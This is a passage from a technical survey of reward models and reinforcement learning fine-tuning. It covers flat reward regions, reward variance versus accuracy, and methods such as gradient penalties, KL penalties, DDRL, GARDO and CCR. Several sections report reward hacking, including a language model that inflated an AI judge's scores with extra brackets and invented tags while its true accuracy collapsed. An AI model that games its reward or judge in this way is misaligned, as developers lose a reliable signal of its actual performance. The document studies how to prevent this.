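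The images in these groups may all be good, so this isn't direct evidence about the floor region. But the arithmetic is the same for eight terrible images whose rewards differ only by the reward model's errors. A policy trained with GRPO would keep changing in a direction set by those errors, whereas HumanGAN's generator stops changing when listeners answer "equal".

### Why accuracy isn't enough

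Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the rewards are. A reward model that assigns rewards of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 to three answers can rank them perfectly and still provide almost no reward variance.

Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some very inaccurate one makes it fast. Their inaccurate model gives one good output a far higher reward than everything else and ranks the others wrongly. With 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy would be at most 0.2%, yet the policy would quickly learn to produce the good output. The proof covers only policies with a separate adjustable number for every output. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well for training and others work badly,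 and Razin and colleagues don't conclude that accuracy is harmful.

Best-of-N sampling generates N outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward, so only the ranking matters, not the size of the gaps between rewards. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal for this method. A developer could use an accurate but nearly flat reward model this way, although all N outputs may be terrible.

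Flatness also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives a high reward to one excellent answer and the same low reward to everything else. Rewards vary widely if the policy produces the excellent answer a third of the time, but not at all if it never does. Razin and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that one reward model can be better than another for one policy and worse for a different policy. This dependence on the policy helps explain why developers usually train a language model on good examples before reinforcement learning.

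### What happened in experiments

Razin and colleagues tested these ideas on the language model Pythia-2.8B. In place of human judgement, they used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, to supply the "true" reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts for which the compared answers came from Pythia. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's rewards while keeping the ranking. The table shows four of the six, along with ArmoRM.

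| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from Pythia | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from Pythia | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| None from Pythia | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but with small gaps between their scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on some of the learned reward models even worked better than training directly on ArmoRM. With longer training, their lower accuracy made the true reward level off sooner and sometimes fall.

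After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule.

They also trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. No single reward model was best for every policy. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest gains in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and those gains didn't carry over to the true reward.

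The experiments cover fairly mild flatness. The largest variance in the table is less than six times the smallest, which changes the theoretical minimum time by a factor of only 1.8. They also don't involve people trying to compare terrible outputs. They support the link between variance and learning speed, but they can't show how flat a reward model becomes in the floor region.

### Which errors near the floor matter?

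A reward model that gives all terrible outputs about the same low score does little harm if the policy rarely produces them. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which outputs gain probability during policy gradient training. Outputs whose predicted rewards are below the policy's current average generally become less likely, so it usually doesn't matter whether the reward model ranks them correctly against each other. Errors on very unlikely outputs also matter little. If a policy mostly writes decent answers, its reward model only needs to score the terrible ones below average.

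But when most of the policy's own outputs are terrible, the average reward is also low, so a bad output can gain probability merely because the reward model rates it slightly above the others. Shang and colleagues prove that a common output with a middling reward can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough. The middling output gains probability faster than the best one because it is already common. Once the policy produces almost nothing else, its reward variance is close to zero, and it takes a long time to shift toward the best output.

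In one simulation, the best output had a reward of 1, a more common one had 0.8 and the rest had −1. The policy first settled on the output with a reward of 0.8. When Shang and colleagues changed that reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best output, so the incorrect reward worked better than the correct one.

Giving raters a finer scale for bad outputs may not always help. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start its response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start of training, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both.

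In some other runs, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit but failed to learn under the all-or-nothing reward. The all-or-nothing reward has its own floor region, because a policy that never follows both instructions gets zero every time. Finer grades can help a policy get off the floor, but it can still get stuck just above it.

Shang and colleagues used their analysis to design a measure of accuracy that ignores errors likely to be harmless. Across 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

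### How accurate are reward models on poor outputs?

The most direct measurement suggests that reward models can do better on weak answers than on strong ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested rubric-based rewards, graded by an AI model, and measured how often the resulting preferences agreed with those of the judge, GPT-4.1. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B-Base, a weak model, they agreed 66–70% of the time, depending on how the rubrics were written. On pairs from the stronger Qwen3-8B, they agreed only 40–49% of the time.

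Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing. Two strong answers can easily meet the same criteria and tie. The weak answers lost to the stronger model's answers about 95% of the time on general prompts, but many were probably readable attempts with obvious mistakes, which are easy to detect with a rubric. Like the lawyers' comparisons described earlier, the result is evidence against a steady decline in accuracy as quality falls. It doesn't show what happens when both answers are gibberish.

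*From Scores to Preferences* (2025) reports that speech reward models rank two clips incorrectly much more often when the clips' average human ratings are close. Even the best model misranked at least 40% of pairs when the gap was smallest. Very poor clips have similar ratings, so one would expect many errors among them, but the analysis doesn't separate pairs of very poor clips from pairs of excellent ones, which can also have similar ratings.

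Another approach is to collect comparisons of bad outputs deliberately. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (2024) has language models choose the better of two wrong answers or grade the correctness of answers from 0 to 5. Such data could fill in part of the floor region if the models' preferences reflect real differences in quality.

Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy among the best outputs matters most anyway. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/τ). If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.2, the factor for the best output is 148 times the factor for the worst. In their calculations, a reward model that ranked only the top 10% of outputs correctly came close to the best possible results when the policy was a moderate distance from the reference policy.

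However, "best" here means the best of what the policy currently produces. If all of its outputs are terrible, so are the top 10% that the reward model has to rank.

### Sharp false peaks

Reward models also have the opposite fault, where a small change to an output produces a large, undeserved jump in reward. A policy can find such a false peak and settle on it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to prevent this by penalising the size of the policy gradient. Their objective is to maximise

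J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the policy's average reward, ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Their argument has three steps:

1. The penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly change the average reward.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely produces two similar outputs with very different rewards.
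3. If the true reward changes gradually, similar outputs should have similar rewards, so having fewer of these large gaps removes one source of error in the reward model.

For the third step, suppose that two outputs are so similar that their true rewards differ by at most 0.5. People would then prefer the better one no more than 62% of the time. A reward model that scores them 4 apart predicts about 98%, so it must be wrong. The proof assumes that outputs vary continuously and follow a normal distribution around an average output. Neither is true of text, and it isn't obvious how to measure the distance between two answers, so the support for using the method on language models comes mainly from experiments.

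Calculating the penalty directly would take a lot of computation, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate its effect. They compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, compute the gradient again and use the difference. In one setup this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

They compared the method with a KL penalty and with no penalty on two sets of tasks. AlpacaFarm contains general instructions, and its figures below are win rates against reference answers, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and its figures are the percentage answered correctly. All the policies were Qwen 2.5 models.

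| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K with a rule-based reward, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K with a rule-based reward, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K with an AI judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
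| GSM8K with an AI judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row, and its advantage was greatest with the AI judge, which was easy to exploit. Without a penalty, the policy learned to raise the judge's ratings by adding extra brackets and invented tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%.

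The AlpacaFarm comparison is more careful than the GSM8K one because Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each penalty. On GSM8K they reused settings from earlier experiments, so a better-tuned KL penalty might narrow the gap. The models are also small by current standards.

Ackermann and colleagues call their method gradient regularisation. The name could also describe HumanDiffusion's anchor term, which alters a gradient too. But in the floor region, the anchor term adds a slope where there is none, while the gradient penalty favours places that are already flat.

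On the example hill, D(x) = exp(−x²/8), suppose a policy always makes the same sound x and training adjusts x directly. At x = 10, the slope is −0.000009, so the penalty is almost zero and does not push the sound towards the hill. Closer in, the penalty makes the climb harder because the sound has to cross steeper ground to reach the top. With γ = 2, it cuts the upward push at x = 3.5 by about 45%. With γ above about 4.5, it reverses the push there, and the sound moves back towards the floor.

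Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown their method avoids regions where the reward is flat but wrong. If a reward model has a broad region of undeservedly high reward, the penalty could even encourage reward hacking, and the small gradient would be a false sign that training was going well. They didn't observe this in their experiments and don't know of a reward model with such a region. But one could arise if developers discard all comparisons between terrible outputs and the reward model extrapolates a high value across them.

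## How else can training be anchored to trusted data?

HumanDiffusion adds its pull towards real data directly to the gradient. Developers can also use trusted examples to train the policy before reinforcement learning, to create labels for the reward model, or to provide a second training target alongside the reward. Many instead penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model already trained on such examples.

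These anchors address different problems. In the floor region, rewards barely differ, so they provide little information about how to improve the policy. In reward hacking, rewards differ, but optimizing for them makes the outputs worse. An anchor can fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

### Starting from good examples

Developers of language models usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the policy to reproduce good answers. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, explain why this helps. Reinforcement learning stalls when the policy's answers earn nearly equal rewards, but supervised training usually does not, because its gradient depends on how improbable the good answer is rather than on differences in reward.

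In the earlier policy with one adjustable number per output, reinforcement learning hardly changes the number for an output y that the policy almost never produces. Supervised training on y changes that number at the rate 1 − π(y), which is close to 1 for such an output. The table adds supervised training to the earlier example of a prompt with one good and one bad answer, and gives the time needed to reach a 50% chance of the good answer.

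| Initial chance of the good answer | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 | 27 |
| 0.001% | 6.3 | 25,000 |

Making the good answer a thousand times rarer only roughly doubles the supervised training time.

Razin and colleagues looked for the problem in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, the model's answers to many prompts received low and nearly equal rewards, and reinforcement learning did little to improve them. The optimiser rescaled each batch's gradient, but that didn't help because prompts with varied rewards still supplied nearly all of it. Raising the learning rate or making the model's answers more random didn't solve the problem either.

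A short supervised stage worked best. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on only 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. The supervised stage only has to make good answers common enough for rewards to differ, and reinforcement learning can then improve the model further. The models are tiny by current standards, so the 1% figure may not hold for other models.

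Initial supervised training supplies missing information, but it doesn't constrain the model once reinforcement learning begins, so it can't prevent reward hacking. HumanDiffusion's sampler also started from the distribution of the recordings, but its samples still failed to converge without the anchor term.

### Turning demonstrations into labels

Ibarz and colleagues had an expert game tester play three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate these demonstrations. During reinforcement learning, the demonstrations stayed in its training data, along with a loss that favoured the expert's actions. In some runs, the demonstrations also provided labels for the reward model.

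To make these automatic labels, the procedure pairs each clip of the agent's early play with a random demonstration clip and marks the demonstration as better. The first batch of 500 pairs contains 1,000 clips, so it yields 1,000 extra labels without human judgment. The reward model learns to rate expert play above early play, which gives the reward a slope even if a person would see no difference between two early clips. As with HumanDiffusion's anchor term, this slope can be computed before people give any ratings, on the assumption that the trusted examples are better. But the labels never rank one early clip above another, so the reward model must infer which early clips are closer to expert play.

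Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so in many pairs neither clip earns any, and the comparison ends in a tie. With preferences alone, the agents made no progress in either game, even with the full 6,800 labels. With demonstrations and automatic labels, they averaged about 3,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye, compared with the expert's averages of about 33,000 and 72,000.

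Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. But in most experiments, a program supplied the preferences by comparing the true game rewards in the clips. When contractors judged the clips instead, the results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because the contractors sometimes rewarded the wrong thing, such as hitting the ball in Pong instead of scoring.

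Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, a racing game in which the expert averaged only 641 points. The agent reached about 1,600 points from preferences alone but 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. Gradually removing the imitation loss improved results in Enduro but worsened them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent needed the expert's guidance. Automatic labels also hurt performance in Breakout, because the expert never used the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall of bricks.

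The demonstrations supplied missing information, but preventing reward hacking required new labels during training. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents' predicted rewards rose while their real scores fell. In the original runs, new labels had corrected such errors as they appeared.

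### Penalising distance from a reference model

A KL penalty acts throughout training. Its usual form, KL(π‖π_ref), called the reverse KL, averages over samples from the policy. It is used to counter reward hacking because it penalizes outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. It can't supply information missing from the rewards. If all outputs receive equal reward, the best policy is the reference itself, however bad its outputs are.

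The penalty also relies on the reference model making sensible predictions for whatever the policy produces. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that this assumption fails during reward hacking. They study diffusion models, which make an image or video by starting with random noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, the penalty depends on the squared difference between the policy's prediction of the noise and the reference model's.

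As training raises the policy's reward, its half-finished videos can stop resembling the reference model's training data. The reference model's predictions for those videos are then unreliable, which makes the penalty unreliable too. Small differences at individual steps can also add up to a large change in the finished video. The log-gradient network in the earlier two-cluster example had the same weakness.

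Ye and colleagues tested this with a penalty ten times as strong as the one in their main comparison. The KL divergence levelled off around the middle of training, but the model's later videos still developed unrealistic noisy textures. A stable KL divergence doesn't guarantee stable quality.

### Training on data alongside the reward

Developers can avoid this problem by calculating the penalty on trusted examples instead of the policy's own outputs. Xu, Liu and colleagues used a simple version of this idea in *ImageReward* (2023). They fitted a reward model, also called ImageReward, to about 137,000 human comparisons of images, then used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

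They also had to deal with a floor region in their training method, ReFL. The generator removes noise over 40 steps, and at any step it can predict the finished image. ImageReward rated the predictions uniformly low up to step 15, and could generally distinguish good images from bad only after step 30. ReFL therefore picks a random step from the last ten, predicts the finished image and passes the gradient of its reward back through that step. This avoids the steps where the reward is uninformative, but adds no information about them. Training was unstable when Xu and colleagues used only the last step.

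ReFL alternates these updates with updates on the generator's original training loss, using real images and their captions, to keep the generator from overfitting to the reward. On 466 prompts from real users, people preferred ReFL's images to the original model's 59% of the time. For RAFT, which repeatedly trains a generator on its own highest-rated images, the figure was 50% after one round and only 21% after three. These results are consistent with real data preventing reward hacking. However, a third method that also used real images was preferred only 40% of the time, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ReFL's loss on real images.

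Ye and colleagues' method, Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), gives this combination a firmer mathematical basis. It uses the forward KL, KL(p_data‖π), which averages over samples from the data. To see how the two directions of KL differ, suppose a policy matches the data except that some of its videos are broken in a particular way. An accurate reference model gives such videos a probability of one in a million, while a faulty one gives them 1%. The penalty in each direction follows from the definition of KL divergence.

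| Share of broken videos | Reverse KL, accurate reference | Reverse KL, faulty reference | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0.69 |

The forward KL doesn't depend on what a reference model predicts for broken videos, so the policy can't exploit errors in those predictions. But it penalizes broken videos less than the reverse KL with an accurate reference does, because a policy that occasionally makes a broken video still gives the good ones almost their full probability.

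Subtracting the forward KL from the average reward would change which policy is best. DDRL keeps the usual optimum by transforming the reward first. For a given prompt, it maximises

E[−exp(−(r(x) − Z)/β)] − KL(p_data‖π)

where the average E is over the policy's outputs x, and β sets how strongly the data restrain the policy. The constant Z is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the data. At the maximum, a small change to the probability of any output leaves the objective unchanged, which requires

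p_data(x) / π(x) = exp(−(r(x) − Z)/β)

Rearranging gives π(x) = p_data(x) · exp((r(x) − Z)/β), where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the usual optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the data distribution in place of the reference model.

For a diffusion model, minimising the forward KL is equivalent to minimising the ordinary training loss on the data. Each iteration of DDRL therefore combines a standard training step with a reinforcement learning step:

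1. Choose a prompt and an example video from the dataset, and have the policy generate eight new videos for the prompt.
2. Standardise each new video's reward within the group, as GRPO does, then divide by β. Call the result A.
3. Add random noise to the example video and measure the squared error in the policy's prediction of that noise.
4. From this error, subtract A times the log-probability of the policy's own denoising step for the new video, and adjust the policy to reduce the total.

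In this practical version, Ye and colleagues leave out the exponential transformation and divide by the standard deviation, so their proof doesn't exactly cover the algorithm they tested.

Unlike the reverse KL, a data loss can also supply missing information. If all eight videos are equally terrible, A gives no useful direction, but the error on the example video still provides a gradient towards the data. HumanDiffusion's anchor term works similarly, since it also points from a noisy copy back to a real example.

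DDRL needs only samples, so developers can generate them from the reference model before training begins if its training data are unavailable. These synthetic examples help preserve what the model already does well, but they can't improve a model whose outputs are all terrible, because the examples would be terrible too.

### Did people prefer the results?

Ye and colleagues compared DDRL with two other reinforcement learning methods on Cosmos2.5, a family of video generators. FlowGRPO uses a reverse KL penalty, while DanceGRPO has no KL penalty and instead starts every video in a group from the same random noise. The reward is the average of three automatic ratings, which score how well a video matches its prompt, its visual quality and its motion quality. The table gives the text-to-video results for the model with 2 billion parameters. The last column is the percentage of comparisons the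 method won against DDRL minus the percentage it lost.

| Method | Reward | Match to prompt | Visual quality | Motion quality | Votes against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.408 | 1.69 | −0.01 | −0.45 | −22.9 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 1.50 | 0.49 | 0.16 | −10.5 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.408 | 1.67 | −0.02 | −0.43 | −6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | 1.76 | 0.24 | −0.19 | 0 |

DanceGRPO earned the highest reward, but voters preferred DDRL's videos. DDRL improved all three ratings, while DanceGRPO raised the two for quality but lowered the one for how closely videos follow their prompts. FlowGRPO's reward didn't change, but voters liked its videos more than you'd expect from its reward.

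These results come from 128 training iterations, because the other methods deteriorated with longer training. After 256 iterations, voters preferred the base model's videos to those from either of the other methods. DDRL's videos still beat the base model's in 32% of comparisons and lost in 16%, with the rest tied.

Voters also preferred DDRL in every other combination of model size, reward and task, though often by a smaller margin. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it led DanceGRPO by 4.9 points on the same task and reward. The votes were blind, but half of the 15 voters were co-authors of the paper and may have recognised their method's style. FlowGRPO and DDRL also use different sampling settings, so the comparison can't show how much of DDRL's advantage comes from the direction of the KL divergence.

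In a second experiment, Ye and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text correctly, using synthetic images from the original model as the data. They compared versions of each method with similar text accuracy to see what else had changed.

| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward rating | Votes against DDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.566 | 1.13 | not given |
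| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| FlowGRPO | 0.845 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 1.14 | 0 |

The other two methods tended to put large captions in the middle of simplified images. DDRL gave up about two percentage points of text accuracy but kept the original model's realistic style. The synthetic examples often contained misspelled text, so they must have helped by preserving everything else in the image.

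Ye and colleagues also tested whether DDRL needs a supervised stage first. They gave one copy of a pretrained video model 20,000 iterations of supervised fine-tuning before DDRL, and applied DDRL directly to another copy using the same dataset. The two reached similar rewards, and their losses on the data were 0.121 and 0.119. A data loss can therefore replace the supervised stage, at least for a model that can already make videos. They didn't test a model that starts in the floor region.

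### Penalising fewer outputs

Penalising every output also discourages better outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore apply the reverse KL penalty only where they suspect reward hacking. Their method checks each image with two reward models outside the training reward. An image that beats 90% of its batch on the training reward but an average of only 30% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.6. GARDO penalises roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty.

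GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, so that an outdated reference doesn't limit learning. To prevent mode collapse, it gives more weight to highly rated images that differ from the others in their group. The table shows the results of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text. HPSv3 is an automatic measure of human preference that GARDO doesn't use in training.

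| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO learned almost as much as the version without a penalty and avoided most of that version's side effects. It was less successful on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions. There it matched the unpenalised version's reward of 0.95, but its HPSv3 rating fell to 9.27. The uniform penalty had a higher HPSv3 rating, 10.17, but reached a reward of only 0.81.

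GARDO lets a model move away from the reference, which can improve results on prompts outside the training range. A model trained with GARDO on prompts for one to nine objects drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 1% for the base model and 9% for a model trained with a uniform penalty of the same strength.

GARDO addresses only reward hacking. If all three reward models give an image a very low score, the image's uncertainty is close to zero and it receives no penalty. GARDO also depends on the additional reward models having different faults from the one used in training, because it can't detect an error that they all share.

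Replacing the reference model can let the policy drift step by step into reward hacking if the reference follows the policy too closely, as Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. Suppose a policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, and the reference resets to the policy each time the average has moved by 0.5. The KL divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.125, but after ten moves in the same direction, the divergence from the original model is 12.5.

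Zhu and colleagues keep a moving reference for learning but add a second penalty for distance from the original pretrained model. They adjust the strength of this penalty according to the reward, so that it allows fast learning early and limits how much the model exploits errors later.

### Training without a KL penalty

Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, argue that choosing which denoising steps to train can make a KL penalty unnecessary. Changes to the early steps, when an image is mostly noise, have the greatest effect on the finished image. Changing every step at once narrows the range of images the model produces. Their method, iADD, starts by training on five of the 20 steps and adds more in stages. While generating training images, it abandons unpromising attempts and makes several versions of promising ones.

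ReFL trains on late steps because its reward model can't evaluate early ones. iADD instead completes several images from the same partly finished attempt and uses their final rewards to decide which attempts to keep. This gives the early steps a signal only if some of the finished images receive higher rewards than others, so it doesn't help when they are all equally bad.

On prompts such as "a cat washing dishes", iADD reached an average reward of 0.383 without a KL penalty and 0.380 with one. The difference was larger on prompts that were hard for the original model, where 78% of iADD's images passed a fixed reward threshold without the penalty and 56% with it. These figures come from separate comparisons, and both use the reward that training optimised. Neupane and colleagues acknowledge that the KL penalty reduced reward hacking, so higher rewards without it don't necessarily mean better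 images.

In a separate test without the penalty, 40 people preferred iADD's images to those from two earlier reinforcement learning methods. But iADD took 7.4 GPU hours to reach a reward that the simpler of the two reached in 2.6.

### Preserving the effect of the prompt

Limiting how far a policy moves doesn't control which abilities it loses. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*, try to protect the way a pretrained image generator responds to its prompt. Developers often strengthen this response with classifier-free guidance, which compares the model's predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference.

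Zheng and colleagues measured the angle between this difference and the change that reinforcement learning had made to the model's predictions. The angle averaged about 93.5 degrees, so the change pointed slightly against the guidance. When they rotated the change towards the guidance without altering its size, the images became clearer and matched their prompts better, but received lower rewards.

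Their method, Conditional Contrast Regularization (CCR), applies this idea during training. It takes the policy's current estimate of the finished image, adds fresh noise and uses a frozen copy of the pretrained model to restore it, once with the prompt and once without. The difference between the two restored images, adjusted to a standard size, gives the direction in which to move the policy's estimate.

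Like HumanDiffusion's anchor term, this gives training a direction even when all the rewards are equal. That direction comes from a pretrained model, which may be unreliable for unusual images. Ye and colleagues raised the same objection to the reverse KL. Adding noise should reduce the problem, because a very noisy image looks more like the noisy images the model was trained on. Zheng and colleagues don't test the method on a policy whose outputs are all terrible.

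They compared CCR with the other anchors on the image generator Z-Image, using four rewards. The table shows results for two of these rewards, with image quality measured by DeQA, an automatic rating. PickScore is a reward model fitted to human preferences.

| Method | GenEval reward | Image quality | PickScore reward | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak KL penalty | 0.938 | 3.24 | 0.842 | 3.71 |
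| KL penalty 100 times stronger | 0.952 | 3.17 | 0.830 | 3.47 |
| DDRL | 0.923 | 3.64 | 0.814 | 3.77 |
| GARDO | 0.758 | 3.36 | 0.749 | 2.47 |
| CCR | 0.960 | 4.33 | 0.830 | 4.35 |

CCR had the best image quality with all four rewards. DDRL beat the weak KL penalty on quality with the two rewards shown here but not with the other two. Strengthening the KL penalty lowered quality every time, which supports the view that distance from the reference is a poor measure of what a policy has lost.

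The comparison is less informative about DDRL and GARDO themselves. Zheng and colleagues ran DDRL on images from another generator, Qwen-Image-2, instead of real images or Z-Image's own outputs. GARDO reached a GenEval reward of 0.758 here, compared with 0.95 in He and colleagues' experiments on a different model, so its settings may not have suited Z-Image. The comparison also uses automatic quality ratings, whereas the evidence for DDRL comes from human votes.

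CCR's advantage depends on the model. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, ordinary reinforcement learning already moved in the same general direction as the guidance, and CCR added less. CCR's strength also needs tuning. When Zheng and colleagues doubled it in an experiment that combined several rewards, the rating for how well images matched their prompts fell from 86.8 to 76.2, below the 85.8 reached with the weak KL penalty.

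## When does an anchor to real data mislead?

An anchor to real data helps in the floor region only if the data are better than the model's outputs and moving towards the data improves those outputs. HumanDiffusion assumes both. The anchor term depends only on where the recordings are, so it stays the same even if either assumption is false.

### Are the trusted data good enough?

Ueda and colleagues assume that real recordings are never poor. That's reasonable for vowels recorded for a research database. Collecting five ratings for each of the 100 recordings would test the assumption and add only 500 ratings to the 12,000 that the method already needs.

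The recordings don't have to be excellent, because almost any voice is better than static. But examples that help a terrible model can hold back a decent one, as the expert's mediocre driving did in Enduro. An anchor should therefore weaken as the outputs approach the quality of the data. HumanDiffusion's anchor weakens to some extent, because the method divides its pull by acceptability.

Biased data cause a different problem, because the anchor pulls towards the majority. Suppose the recordings come from two groups of speakers, at −4 and +4 on a one-dimensional map, with 90% from the group at +4. With HumanDiffusion's blur of 10, the average anchor arrow at −4 points towards 2.9, even though the minority's voices sound perfectly natural. This does little harm if listeners' ratings are informative. If acceptability forms a hill with a standard deviation of 1 around each group and b = −0.01,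 the anchor moves the minority's peak by 0.07. But if listeners can't distinguish the bad sounds between the groups, a sound at −1 moves towards 3.1, although it is closer to the minority.

Data can also go out of date. A set of model answers written in 2024 may name officials who have since left office. He et al. show how a KL penalty preserves such answers. Under the best policy, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities is their ratio under the reference, multiplied by exp(difference in reward / τ). If the reference gives the new name a thousandth as often as the old one, the new name's reward must be 6.9τ higher to make the two equally likely. An answer that the reference never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. The same is true of DDRL, with the dataset in place of the reference. Developers can replace outdated examples, which is usually easier than collecting enough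 new ratings to outweigh them.

### Does the direct path improve the output?

Now suppose that the two groups are the same size and the sounds between them are poor. For a scattered point x̂, the recordings it could have come from have an average position of

4 · tanh(4x̂ / σ²)

where σ is the blur and each group is narrow enough to treat as a single point. The anchor arrow points towards this average.

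| Blur σ | Where the anchor points from x = 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 4.0 |

With a blur of 10, a point at x = 1 has a 52% chance of having come from the group at +4 and a 48% chance of having come from the group at −4. The arrow therefore points to 0.16, deeper into the poor middle. It points outwards only if the blur is less than about 4, half the distance between the groups.

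*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical physics to study when a sample's group becomes fixed as a diffusion model removes noise. In this example, the paper's formula puts that point at a blur of 3.9, almost the same value.

HumanDiffusion's division by acceptability makes the problem worse. If listeners rate everything between −2 and 2 at 0.01 and b = −0.01, the resulting log-gradient corresponds to a density that peaks at zero. Samples in that region would be about five times as dense at zero as at the edges, although nobody likes any of the sounds there.

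Outputs midway between two types of real data are sometimes good. For example, a voice halfway between a typical man's and a typical woman's can sound natural, and training on listeners' ratings can then preserve it. Nobody can tell from the recordings alone whether such a voice will sound natural.

Using less blur fixes the direction, but with σ = 2 almost no scattered points would land more than 10 units from a recording, so the network would have to extrapolate beyond that distance. Reducing the blur in stages avoids this. A sound at x = 20 first moves toward 2.7 under a blur of 10, and a blur of 2 then takes it close to 4. Even if the wide blur has already brought a sound to 0.16, a blur of 2 can still move it close to 4, with successive targets of 0.63, 2.2 and 3.9.

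Sampling in stages also helps put the right share of samples in each cluster. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* tested this on two clusters that hold one fifth and four fifths of the data. Ordinary Langevin sampling got the proportions wrong even with exact log-gradients, because the log-gradient inside a cluster doesn't depend on how much of the data the cluster holds. Sampling with gradually decreasing noise got them right.

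The blur can also be too small. Biroli and colleagues show that below a certain noise level, the exact log-gradient leads each sample back to a single training example. The number of examples needed to prevent this grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the data have a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, their formula implies that a blur of 1 requires about 32 examples in ten dimensions and about a thousand trillion in a hundred. In practice, networks avoid much of this copying because they learn a smoother gradient than the exact one.

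### Distance between images and between texts

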